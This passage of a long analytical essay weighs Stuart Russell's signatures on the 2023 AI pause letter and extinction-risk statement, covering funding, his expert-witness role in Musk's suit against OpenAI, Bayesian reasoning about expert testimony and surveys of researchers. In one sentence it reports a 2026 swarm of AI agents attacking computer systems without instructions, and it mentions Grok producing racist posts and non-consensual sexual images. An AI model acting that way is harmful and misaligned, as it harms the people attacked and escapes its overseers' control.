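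Either way, the pause would not have hurt Musk. xAI had no model close to GPT-4, so it could have spent the six months hiring, buying chips and training up to the limit while OpenAI waited. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk why he had not disclosed the new company when he signed. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter". That is a poor answer, because even if a letter binds no one, people read a signature differently when they know the signer is about to enter the market.

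Savitt also implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers argued that the lawsuit was a tactic to slow a rival, which Musk denied (The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*). As Musk's rival, OpenAI had its own reasons to argue this.

The best evidence that Musk was sincere is that he worried about AI long before he founded xAI. He gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research in 2015, and he helped found OpenAI that year partly because he did not trust Google with the technology. He could have been frightened of AI and also pleased by the idea of OpenAI stopping for six months.

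Musk's donations raised suspicions about the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as well. Margaret Mitchell, a former head of ethical AI research at Google, said the letter's account of AI "benefits the supporters of FLI", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving €3,531,696, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. But that year Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, also gave the institute cryptocurrency that it later valued at about $665 million, so it hardly depended on Musk by the time its staff wrote the letter.

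Russell had no company that needed time to catch up, but he was working on a rival approach to AI, machines that are uncertain about what people want. A pause in building larger LLMs might have helped that approach compete for money and talent. At the end of 2025 he said he hoped that a collapse in AI investment would give researchers a decade to "redirect the technology" towards safe systems. This interest, of a sort, is hard to separate from his opinion, because he works on the approach he thinks is safer. He does not seem to have directly answered the charge about slowing rivals.

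### The harms that already exist

Mitchell, Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major had a particular reason to object to the pause letter, which cited their 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" as evidence of the risks from AI with "human-competitive intelligence". They did not think such AI existed. Their paper argued that LLMs string words together without understanding them, and described the social and environmental costs of building ever larger ones.

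Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots*, a paper cited in the pause letter, published a reply on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported. They were not surprised that the Future of Life Institute had written such a letter, but were "dismayed" that so many computing professionals had signed it, as quoted in *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023). That criticism applies directly to Russell. Their own priorities for regulation were transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices, according to *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR.

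Kapoor and Narayanan made the most detailed case. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were among the main risks, but argued that the signatories had picked a speculative version of each.

| | The letter's worry | What Kapoor and Narayanan thought more pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Floods of propaganda | People trusting wrong answers; CNET found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted with an automated tool |
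| Work | Machines taking all the jobs | Companies using artists' work without payment, and paying less than $2 an hour to people who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT |
| Safety | Loss of control of civilisation | Hackers getting at personal data through AI assistants, or spreading worms through them |

Their security warning has held up particularly well, since AI agents with access to email and files gave hackers more to attack.

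The extinction statement drew the same objection. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Bender listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the history of technology gives more reason to fear the people who control a technology than the technology itself.

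A company benefits if legislators spend their time on imaginary future systems instead of fining it for the one it sells now, but that doesn't show that company heads intended this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* accepts that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract people from present harms, but questions whether talk of extinction gave them the opportunity. Companies also worry openly about immediate harms, because those damage their brands. Musk is more open to the charge of distraction because his chatbot Grok has posted racist messages and made sexual images of people without their consent. Axios noted that neither subject had come up in the trial's first week.

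The charge is weakest against Russell, who had put present harms before extinction in his Senate testimony. In the World Economic Forum interview, he spoke at length about a chatbot that had invented a sexual harassment case and accused a real person. He also made a criticism that could have come from Bender, saying that companies answered complaints about offensive output by telling users to write better prompts, which he summarized as "blame the victim".

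But people who saw only Russell's name under the extinction statement could not tell whether he also cared about wrongful arrests. The statement was a single sentence about extinction, and he chose to sign it in that form.

Russell complained that the argument over AI was becoming tribal, as the one over nuclear power had. He answered the charge of fearmongering by saying, "We're not predicting doom." He meant that the outcome depends on what people do, and that AI could be safe and beneficial if developers got it right. That is a fair answer to LeCun's remark about prophets of doom, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the warnings are a distraction, because a conditional warning can take up as much space in a newspaper as a prediction.

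Russell went on to say that "we need to work on containment", but Kapoor and Narayanan thought containment was the wrong idea altogether. They pointed out that a compressed model about as good as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop. They preferred to treat AI as an issue of product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for search engines and medical tools. Russell's ban on unlicensed medical advice would fit their approach well, and they disagreed with him mainly about systems that did not exist yet.

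### Testing the distraction charge

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. In 2024 they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

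Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, divided each sample into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risks, another read about immediate risks, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

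The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. Results in brackets were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | (+0.12) |
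| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | (+0.36) | (+0.07) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | (−0.42) | (+0.11) |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first study they increased it slightly. In the third study, every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

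Only one result supports the distraction charge, a fall of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in the second study. It narrowly missed statistical significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. Even if it were real, the fall would be small, and it did not reappear in the larger third study.

So the experiments give good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, in which a person who reads about extinction stops worrying about bias. But the researchers asked everyone directly about present harms, which reminded them of those harms. Outside an experiment, the distraction might be that nobody asks. The control group also read no news at all, whereas in a real newspaper an article about extinction may replace one about wrongful arrests.

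The experiments also did not measure what officials or funders do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the findings are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they leave open questions about institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Kapoor and Narayanan worried mainly about these institutional effects, complaining that science-fiction fears had diverted resources from real risks.

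### Who pays for Russell's research

Russell's clearest financial interest in 2023 was his research centre, CHAI. Open Philanthropy gave it about $5.6 million at its launch and in 2021 promised another $11.4 million over five years. The two grants total about $17 million, or $1.7 million a year. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, and the Future of Life Institute also supported the centre's early research. The institute's earlier grant to Russell came from a programme funded largely by Musk's $10 million, so some of Musk's money had reached Russell's research long before either man signed the pause letter.

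CHAI would have more trouble raising money if its funders stopped worrying about control of AI, which gives Russell a reason not to change his mind. But funding is a poor explanation of how he formed his views, because he was warning about AI in 2014, two years before CHAI opened. Open Philanthropy was looking for researchers who took the risk seriously, so his opinions probably brought in the grants.

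The funders had also supported AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. A professor who only wanted to please them would have had no obvious reason to call for a halt to those companies' most important work.

### Musk's expert witness

Three years after the pause letter, Russell earned a large fee from one side in a fight between two AI companies. Musk's lawyers hired him as an expert witness in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleged that the company had broken its promise to remain a nonprofit. Press reports usually put his fee at $5,000 an hour, including those in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) and SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*.

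The CSR Journal's *Stuart Russell Testifies for Elon Musk at $5,000/Hour* has the most detail, though it names no source. It reports that Russell charged $5,000 an hour for the first 40 hours and $1,500 after that, and that he expected about $235,000 in all, or 20% of his income for the year. Those figures imply roughly 63 hours of work and an annual income of nearly $1.2 million. Musk's family office, Excession, handled the payments. The Verge's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks* put the initial rate at $4,000.

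The fee can't explain what Russell signed in 2023, but it matters for his later comments on Musk and OpenAI. He gave pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025 and discussed both Musk and Altman in an interview that month. The published interview does not mention his work for Musk's lawyers. Russell may have told the journalist about it, but readers needed to know about it too. His comments on Musk were not flattering, though. "He's in the race," he said, adding that they had not talked for years and that he didn't know how Musk had ended up where he was.

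The Decoder reported that OpenAI's lawyers, trying to keep Russell out of court, wrote that he had "made a career giving public lectures warning that AI might kill off humanity". They were accusing him, too, of having a personal interest in the warnings. He has gained a large audience from them, but he had written the field's standard textbook long before he was known for them.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let Russell testify on three of his four opinions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). He could say that AI was powerful, that it posed substantial risks without more research on controlling it, and that companies and governments had strong incentives to pursue AGI anyway. She excluded the fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately. Russell had cited other people's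 estimates of the probability of extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that he did not adopt them as his own. An expert witness may not simply pass on hearsay, and she thought the estimates were more likely to prejudice the jury than to help it.

On 30 April Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again to get the subject admitted. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that he told the judge, "We all could die because of AI." She refused and said this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). She also found it ironic that Musk was building a company in the same business despite these risks.

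She applied the rules of evidence and did not decide whether AI could cause extinction. Her ruling does expose a weakness in Russell's public arguments. He often quotes alarming probabilities from company heads but declines to give his own, so a listener can easily assume he has checked theirs.

In court on 4 May, Russell first discussed algorithmic discrimination, which he said was "much more widespread" than people expect, then chatbots that reinforce delusions, and then lost jobs (*Individual vs. systemic risk* (2026)). The order matches his Senate testimony but is weaker evidence of his priorities, because the judge had forbidden him to talk about extinction. He also told the jury that whichever company reached AGI first would have a very big advantage, a warning that applied to his client's company as much as to OpenAI.

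OpenAI's lawyers established in cross-examination that Russell had not assessed the company's structure or its specific safety policies, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*. On 18 May the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026), so it never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

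### Why motives matter less for arguments

A motive is a reason to doubt a person's word, but it can't show that an argument is wrong. A study finding that a pesticide causes cancer may be right even if a competitor of the pesticide's maker paid for it, and other scientists can check the method and repeat the study. Likewise, anyone can examine Russell's argument about badly specified objectives, regardless of who pays him.

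Motives matter more when people have to take somebody's word for something. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and then hears an expert warn about it. With invented numbers:

- A disinterested expert would give the warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so the listener's estimate should rise from 20% to 50%.
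- An expert who profits from warnings would give it 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% if it were not. The warning is only one and a half times as likely if the danger is real, and the estimate should rise to about 27%.

The second expert's warning still counts for something, but much less. A warning from an expert who would *lose* money by giving it should count for more than the disinterested expert's.

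Nobody can check some of Russell's claims, such as his story about the company head and the Chernobyl-sized disaster, so his interests and his record of honesty matter in judging them. His fee from Musk is a good reason to be more careful with his private stories about OpenAI and its competitors, but no reason to reject the King Midas argument, which he was making years before the lawsuit.

### Who would not sign in 2025

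The signatories of the extinction statement gave up almost nothing by signing it. The October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it was safe and the public wanted it. That prohibition would have stopped the leading companies from pursuing their main goal. Russell signed the statement, but Altman, Amodei and Musk did not.

The company heads' decisions fit the charge of self-interest. Altman and Amodei signed a warning when it had no consequences for them and declined to sign when it threatened their business. Musk signed the pause letter when he had no AI model of his own to pause, and by October 2025 he was competing to develop AI himself.

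Honest disagreement could explain the refusals too. Amodei worries about authoritarian states, and Anthropic argued in 2026 that a meaningful slowdown would need agreement between well-resourced laboratories in several countries, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. But the signatories asked for a ban on everyone, not for one company to stop alone. A company head who would gladly stop if everyone else did could have signed without conceding anything. He would have a principled reason to refuse only if he doubted that China would obey the ban or objected to its terms.

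Russell blamed the investors, who he said "are not going to tolerate anyone who has second thoughts about this." He meant this partly as a defence of the company heads, who he believes are frightened of the race they are in. But if he is right, they say in public only what their investors will accept, so their signatures on the extinction statement are weaker evidence of what they think.

The result is more favourable for Russell. A prohibition on superintelligence would hit the largest companies first, so anyone trying to protect them from competition would have little reason to sign it. It would also have restrained Musk's xAI. Expert witnesses usually write a report before they give pre-trial testimony, so Russell was probably already working for Musk's lawyers that October. If so, he signed a call to ban what his client was trying to build.

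The statement is a much weaker test of Russell's interest in CHAI, his centre. Somebody would have to fund the safety research needed to lift the ban, and CHAI does that kind of research, so signing was unlikely to harm it.

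## What a senior scientist's signature is evidence of

Most people who saw Russell's name under the two texts had not read his testimony, and many could not have judged the technical parts if they had. They had to decide how far to trust him. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asked how a novice in that position can choose sensibly between experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence:

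- the arguments each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- credentials, and other experts' opinion of each one's competence
- interests and biases
- track record

A signature alone does badly on the first of these because it comes with no argument. But Russell has argued his case at length elsewhere, and an outsider can follow some of it unaided. Anyone can see, for example, that a machine can't reach its goal once it has been switched off. Other steps are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning a novice can't check them, such as whether training an LLM to imitate people gives it their goals.

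For claims that a layperson can't check, Goldman suggests watching how the experts handle objections. An expert who answers every objection while the opponent leaves several unanswered probably knows more, although quick, smooth replies may only reflect practice. Russell does well on this test when critics say that regulation kills innovation, but worse when they ask who would profit from his rules, because he has hardly answered that question.

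Russell's fee from Musk and his centre's funding are reasons for some caution. To show how much money can matter, Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports paid for by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those paid for by drug companies. He also warns that a whole field may exaggerate its findings to attract funds, which is harder to spot because colleagues share the bias. AI safety researchers could exaggerate the risks of AI in this way, though researchers who build AI for a living could also understate them.

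### What the textbook qualifies him to judge

The Center for AI Safety told the press that Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the standard textbook on AI. Writing it is a real credential, but it counts for more on some questions than on others.

Goldman separates a field's primary questions, which its researchers are trying to answer, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what leading researchers think of it. A textbook author has to know the answers to the secondary questions across the whole field, which few specialists do. As a textbook author, Russell is therefore a very good witness when he says that nobody understands how GPT-4 works internally, or that nobody has a proven method of controlling AGI. If such a method existed, he would almost certainly have heard of it.

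Russell is a less obvious authority on LLMs. The latest edition of the textbook predates ChatGPT, and its contributing writers included Jacob Devlin, who led the work on Google's language model BERT, and Ian Goodfellow, a specialist in deep learning. When Russell wanted to know whether GPT-4 had goals, he asked a Microsoft researcher who had tested it. Ilya Sutskever, who also signed the extinction statement, is a better authority if the reader wants first-hand knowledge of LLMs, since the center credited him with work on every version of GPT.

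Writing a textbook or building a model doesn't teach anyone to forecast. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts making judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices, or even than chance. That is too broad to be true of every field. Weather forecasters do well, but they find out the next day whether they were right, and nobody gets that kind of practice at predicting human extinction.

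A pause also raises questions of law, economics and diplomacy, on which computer scientists have no special authority. Russell has slightly more than most, because his seismic monitoring work for the nuclear test-ban treaty was about checking whether countries comply.

### His record as a forecaster

Goldman thought a track record might be a novice's best evidence of who is an expert. His example is a prediction, made in 2000, that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 can't tell whether it is right, but people in Santa Fe on that day can check by looking at the sky. By checking enough predictions like this, a novice can identify an expert without having the same expertise.

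Some of Russell's predictions can now be checked. Events have supported his early sense that a route to AGI might be taking shape, and roughly supported his later view that making LLMs bigger would not be enough. His clearest mistake was to suggest that LLMs might have reached a plateau. That underestimated AI, which should reassure anyone who suspects him of habitually overselling it.

All of these were predictions about what AI would be able to do. Nobody can score him on extinction in the same way, because no one would survive to check if it happened, and if it doesn't, he can say that people took precautions. An outsider could fairly score him on smaller losses of control, and the swarm of AI agents that attacked computer systems without instructions in 2026 is a point in his favour. But a swarm that people manage to stop falls far short of the permanent loss of control he warns about.

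### Signing before and after a change of mind

Suppose an outsider in spring 2023 wants to know whether GPT-4 has revealed something new and alarming about AI, and initially puts the chance at 20%. Two scientists sign a warning. One has issued such warnings for years and would probably sign anyway, while the other has never signed one. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Long-time warner | Recent convert |
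|---|---|---|
| Chance of signing if GPT-4 is alarming | 95% | 40% |
| Chance of signing if it is not | 85% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio (first row divided by second) | 1.12 | 8 |
| Outsider's estimate after seeing the signature | 22% | 67% |

The outsider gets the last row by converting 20% to odds of 1 to 4, multiplying by the likelihood ratio and converting the result back to a percentage. The long-time warner's signature barely changes the estimate, but a refusal from the same person would have lowered it from 20% to about 8%.

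Russell most resembles the long-time warner in signing the extinction statement, which he would probably have signed in any year since 2014. The pause letter is a little different, because supporting a halt was new for him and the "sparks" paper had weakened his doubts about LLMs. If the chance that he would have signed the letter even if GPT-4 had not been alarming was 60% rather than 85%, the outsider's estimate should rise to 28%.

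Russell's long-held opinion is still evidence that AI will be hard to control, but an outsider should have taken it into account when he first reached it. An outsider who treats his 2023 signatures as new evidence of this, as if GPT-4 had persuaded him, counts the same opinion twice.

Yoshua Bengio is much closer to being a convert. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he said, "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago", and attributed the change to an unexpected acceleration in AI. According to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI might surpass people. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to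 ignore the harmful uses of his research and had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI.

Scientists find it painful to conclude that their life's work may be dangerous, so Bengio had a strong reason to resist the idea. He wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would really like somebody to convince him there was no need to worry.

Bengio's conversion is limited evidence. He had already been interested in the subject for about a decade. Russell himself had pointed out that people can't help seeing a mind behind fluent prose, and a visceral reaction to a chatbot might be partly due to that tendency, which would make it a weaker reason to change one's mind. Journalists are also more likely to interview a famous scientist who has become alarmed than one of the many who looked at ChatGPT and carried on with their work. If a hundred researchers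 of Bengio's rank reconsidered and only a few changed their minds, each conversion is weaker evidence than it looks on its own.

### Signatures that share a source

The long lists of names under both texts may show less agreement than they seem to. Goldman explains why with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a novice has taken the guru's opinion into account, the followers' agreement adds no further evidence, even if there are thousands of them.

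He proves it with the same likelihood ratios. If X and Y both sign, the evidence from their two signatures is the product of two fractions:

(chance X signs if the danger is real ÷ chance X signs if it is not) × (chance Y signs *given that X has* if the danger is real ÷ the same chance if it is not)

If Y always copies X, both chances in the second fraction are 100%, and the fraction equals 1. The fraction is also 1 if Y follows X 40% of the time whether or not the danger is real. Y's signature adds evidence only if Y would have been less likely to follow X had X been wrong.

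The effect on a list of ten names is large. In this invented example, an outsider again starts at 20%, and the first signature has a likelihood ratio of 2.

| The other nine signers | Combined ratio | Outsider's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each reached the same view independently (ratio of 2 each) | 1,024 | 99.6% |
| Each mostly followed the first but thought about it a little (ratio of 1.1 each) | 4.7 | 54% |
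| Each simply followed the first | 2 | 33% |

Many signers of the pause letter shared influences. Before publishing it, the Future of Life Institute consulted Russell and Bengio and approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures. The letter also cited Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Someone who signed after reading the book, or after seeing Russell's name at the top of the letter, was partly repeating Russell's opinion.

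But scientists don't usually follow anyone slavishly. Goldman allows that a person's agreement with an expert adds evidence if the person has heard the expert's reasons and looked for objections the expert missed. Some signers surely did this, which would put the list somewhere between the extremes in the table, but nobody can say where without knowing why people signed.

### What the signers had in mind

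Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to find out why people signed the pause letter. For their course paper, *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed 143 early signatories. They took the first hundred with public addresses and added nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 replies and spoke to 21 people.

Almost none of these people seriously hoped for a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe that any signatory expected one. Several disliked the text. Moshe Vardi, a well-known computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Most did not share the apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter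 and worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs or the power of a few companies.

They signed because they wanted somebody to pay attention. Some hoped to give developers an excuse to be cautious. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist in Vancouver, thought the letter provided "some cover" for companies that wanted to slow down. Others wanted to reach regulators or the public. All of them thought that AI companies were moving too fast, and none would leave AI entirely to the free market.

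Baeza-Yates also said he knew the letter might have an impact because of its main signatories. He therefore signed partly because the names already on it could bring it publicity.

The sample is small and leans towards MIT, and people with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves than people who simply agreed. Still, the interviewees approved what the students wrote about them, and the reasons they gave closely match the one Russell gave in the *Guardian*. For him and most of the interviewees, signing meant something like "slow down and take this seriously", and only loosely "stop training for six months".

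### Real names and false ones

A name on an open letter is useful evidence to an outsider only if that person signed it. The early list of signatories for the pause letter included Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun. LeCun said publicly that he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise.

A false signature does the most damage when the name is surprising. Readers who believed LeCun had signed would have thought one of the field's best-known sceptics had changed his mind, which would have been much stronger evidence than Russell's real signature. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 signatures within two months, far more than the Future of Life Institute's own counter showed three years later. The institute's tighter checks may explain the difference, since the larger figure probably included names that nobody had checked yet.

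The Center for AI Safety avoided the problem by checking with each signer. Such checks show that a person agreed to be listed, but not that they read the text carefully or accepted all of it. This limitation matters for a text as long as the pause letter, but hardly matters for the one-sentence extinction-risk statement.

Russell's own signatures are beyond doubt, since he has publicly acknowledged both.

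### What researchers think when somebody asks them all

A list of signatures leaves out everyone who declined to sign, while surveys try to reach people who would never volunteer. Volunteers can also differ greatly from the field they seem to represent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that, before the event, put the average chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI at 50.5%. AI researchers who had answered a similar question averaged 16.2%, and half of them gave 5% or less.

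The researchers' figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It was conducted in October 2023, about five months after the extinction statement. The average is higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites another result, that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

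Katja Grace defended the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ* against the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to respond. The invitation did not mention risk, her team paid respondents, and 15% of the people they contacted took part. The median answer was also 5% among researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

That last result is good evidence against the charge that activists swamped the survey. But it also suggests that many respondents gave the figure without much thought, so the figure is a poor guide to the size of the risk. Grace herself wrote that there was little reason to think the forecasts were highly reliable. She valued them mainly because they countered the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI was worried.

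O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, objected to asking for probabilities at all, because doing so treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. In the summer of 2024 they asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). They also found that 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI at least matched the risks.

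They analysed 4,260 responses, more than Grace and colleagues had, but from a smaller share of the people invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, while the responses they analysed came from about 4% of the 99,516 people they invited.

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about their house, yet most of them buy fire insurance. Likewise, a researcher can worry mostly about misinformation but still put the chance of extinction at 5% and think that is far too high. Neither survey included a question about whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, which is the position in the statement Russell signed.

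Surveys from the time are less useful for interpreting the pause letter, because someone could hold the views reported in them and still oppose a pause. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the main AI research association, in which 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. They also cite a Pew survey in which AI experts, like the public, wanted more regulation.

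Opinion has since moved towards slowing down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Slowing and stopping are different policies, so this result doesn't show that a majority favoured a pause.

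*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) has 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They know the newest models first-hand, and many would presumably lose money if progress slowed, so they do well on Goldman's tests of knowledge and interest. They asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI research, so that the world would have the option of gaining time, but they did not ask it to slow anything yet.

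### Equally senior people who disagree

Bengio, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Bengio signed both texts, Hinton signed only the extinction statement, and LeCun signed neither. All three are at least as well qualified as Russell to judge neural networks, so credentials can't settle who is right. Bengio wondered how generally rational colleagues with the same humanist values could disagree so strongly, and argued for more humility.

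Larger groups dissented as well. On 18 July 2023 the British Computer Society, the professional body for IT in Britain, published an open letter whose more than 1,370 signatories insisted that "A.I. is not an existential threat to humanity" (Taylor, 2023, *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*). The society had already called the proposed pause unrealistic and said it would help bad actors.

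The society's letter had nearly four times as many signatures as the extinction statement had at its launch, but that doesn't make it stronger evidence. Its signers were mostly based in Britain and included company founders and chief executives as well as academics, and many IT professionals have never done AI research. The signers were also all responding to a letter that the society wrote and circulated. The society had its own interest, because it grants professional qualifications and its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, wanted licensed professionals to create and manage AI.

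The disagreement was narrower than reported in the headlines. The signatories thought AI would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about it, and they wanted strong regulation and international cooperation. Russell largely agrees, but he differs from them on what happens if people make the wrong decisions.

### Agreement on a risk and agreement on a policy

Russell's signature on the extinction statement is good evidence that a scientist who knows the whole field and the objections thinks the danger is real. That is enough to refute the idea that only outsiders and cranks believe it. No number of signatures could show that most researchers agree, but the surveys suggest that many see at least some risk. An outsider would be unwise to dismiss the danger without looking at the arguments. The signature is not evidence of how large the danger is, since the statement doesn't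 mention its size and Russell declines to estimate it.

Russell's signature on the pause letter is good evidence that developers did not understand what they were releasing, because AI is his field. It is weak evidence that a six-month halt was the right response, because that depends on how companies and governments would behave, and he has little expertise in that. He also preferred a different rule. Hinton signed only the extinction statement, which shows that a well-informed person could accept the risk without supporting the pause. The best expert support for slowing down came in 2026 from people who had worked with much stronger models, so it can't show that a pause was right for the models of 2023.

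## What the signatures did in the press, public opinion and government

Both organisers cited Russell's textbook when they introduced him to the public. The Future of Life Institute listed him second on the pause letter's page, after Bengio, as a Berkeley professor, director of the Center for Intelligent Systems and co-author of the standard textbook. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's press release listed Russell and Peter Norvig directly after the chief executives and credited them with "the standard textbook on Artificial Intelligence".

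The center filled the rest of that list with similar superlatives, such as the two most cited computer scientists and an author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Bengio qualified under three headings. A journalist who had never heard of these people could see that they were eminent. But the release's opening paragraph names only four signatories, Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Hassabis, so a reporter who relied on it would have left Russell out.

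### Musk's headlines

Reporters mostly ignored Russell's textbook. Of ten outlets that covered the pause letter in late March 2023, at least five named Russell, but none of the five introduced him as a textbook author. Eight of the ten headlines named Musk, and none of those eight named Russell. The ten are well-known outlets, not a random sample.

*Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023), in *Fortune*, named seven signatories, including a co-founder of Pinterest, but not Russell. TIME's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that some of AI's most distinguished academics had signed, but did not name them. CNN's *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause* (Kelly, 2023) named only Musk as a signatory. An earlier version of the report had also included Bill Gates and Sam Altman, whose names the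 institute later removed from its list. The New York Times' *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I* and Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023) both listed Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, and Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, after Musk.

Bloomberg gave Russell the most prominence, naming him between Musk and Wozniak in its opening sentence, as reprinted by Carrier Management (2023). Reuters called him "a pioneer of research in the field" in the version KSL published as *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*, and an "AI heavyweight", along with Bengio, in TechCentral's *Musk, other experts urge pause on AI development* (2023). The Verge (2023) put him first in its list of well-known AI researchers and chief executives. A World Economic Forum news round-up (2023) described him as director of the Center for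 Intelligent Systems, which few readers had probably heard of, and didn't mention his textbook, which many computer science students owned.

The BBC also let Russell explain his concerns in *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training*. He spoke first about disinformation, lost jobs and the damage to education from plagiarism, and only then about a possible threat to human control of civilisation. He thought sensible precautions were "a small price to pay". In the next paragraph, Arvind Narayanan accused the letter's signatories of ignoring harms that were already happening. His criticism was fair to some of the coverage, but it didn't fit Russell's comments.

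### The executives' headlines

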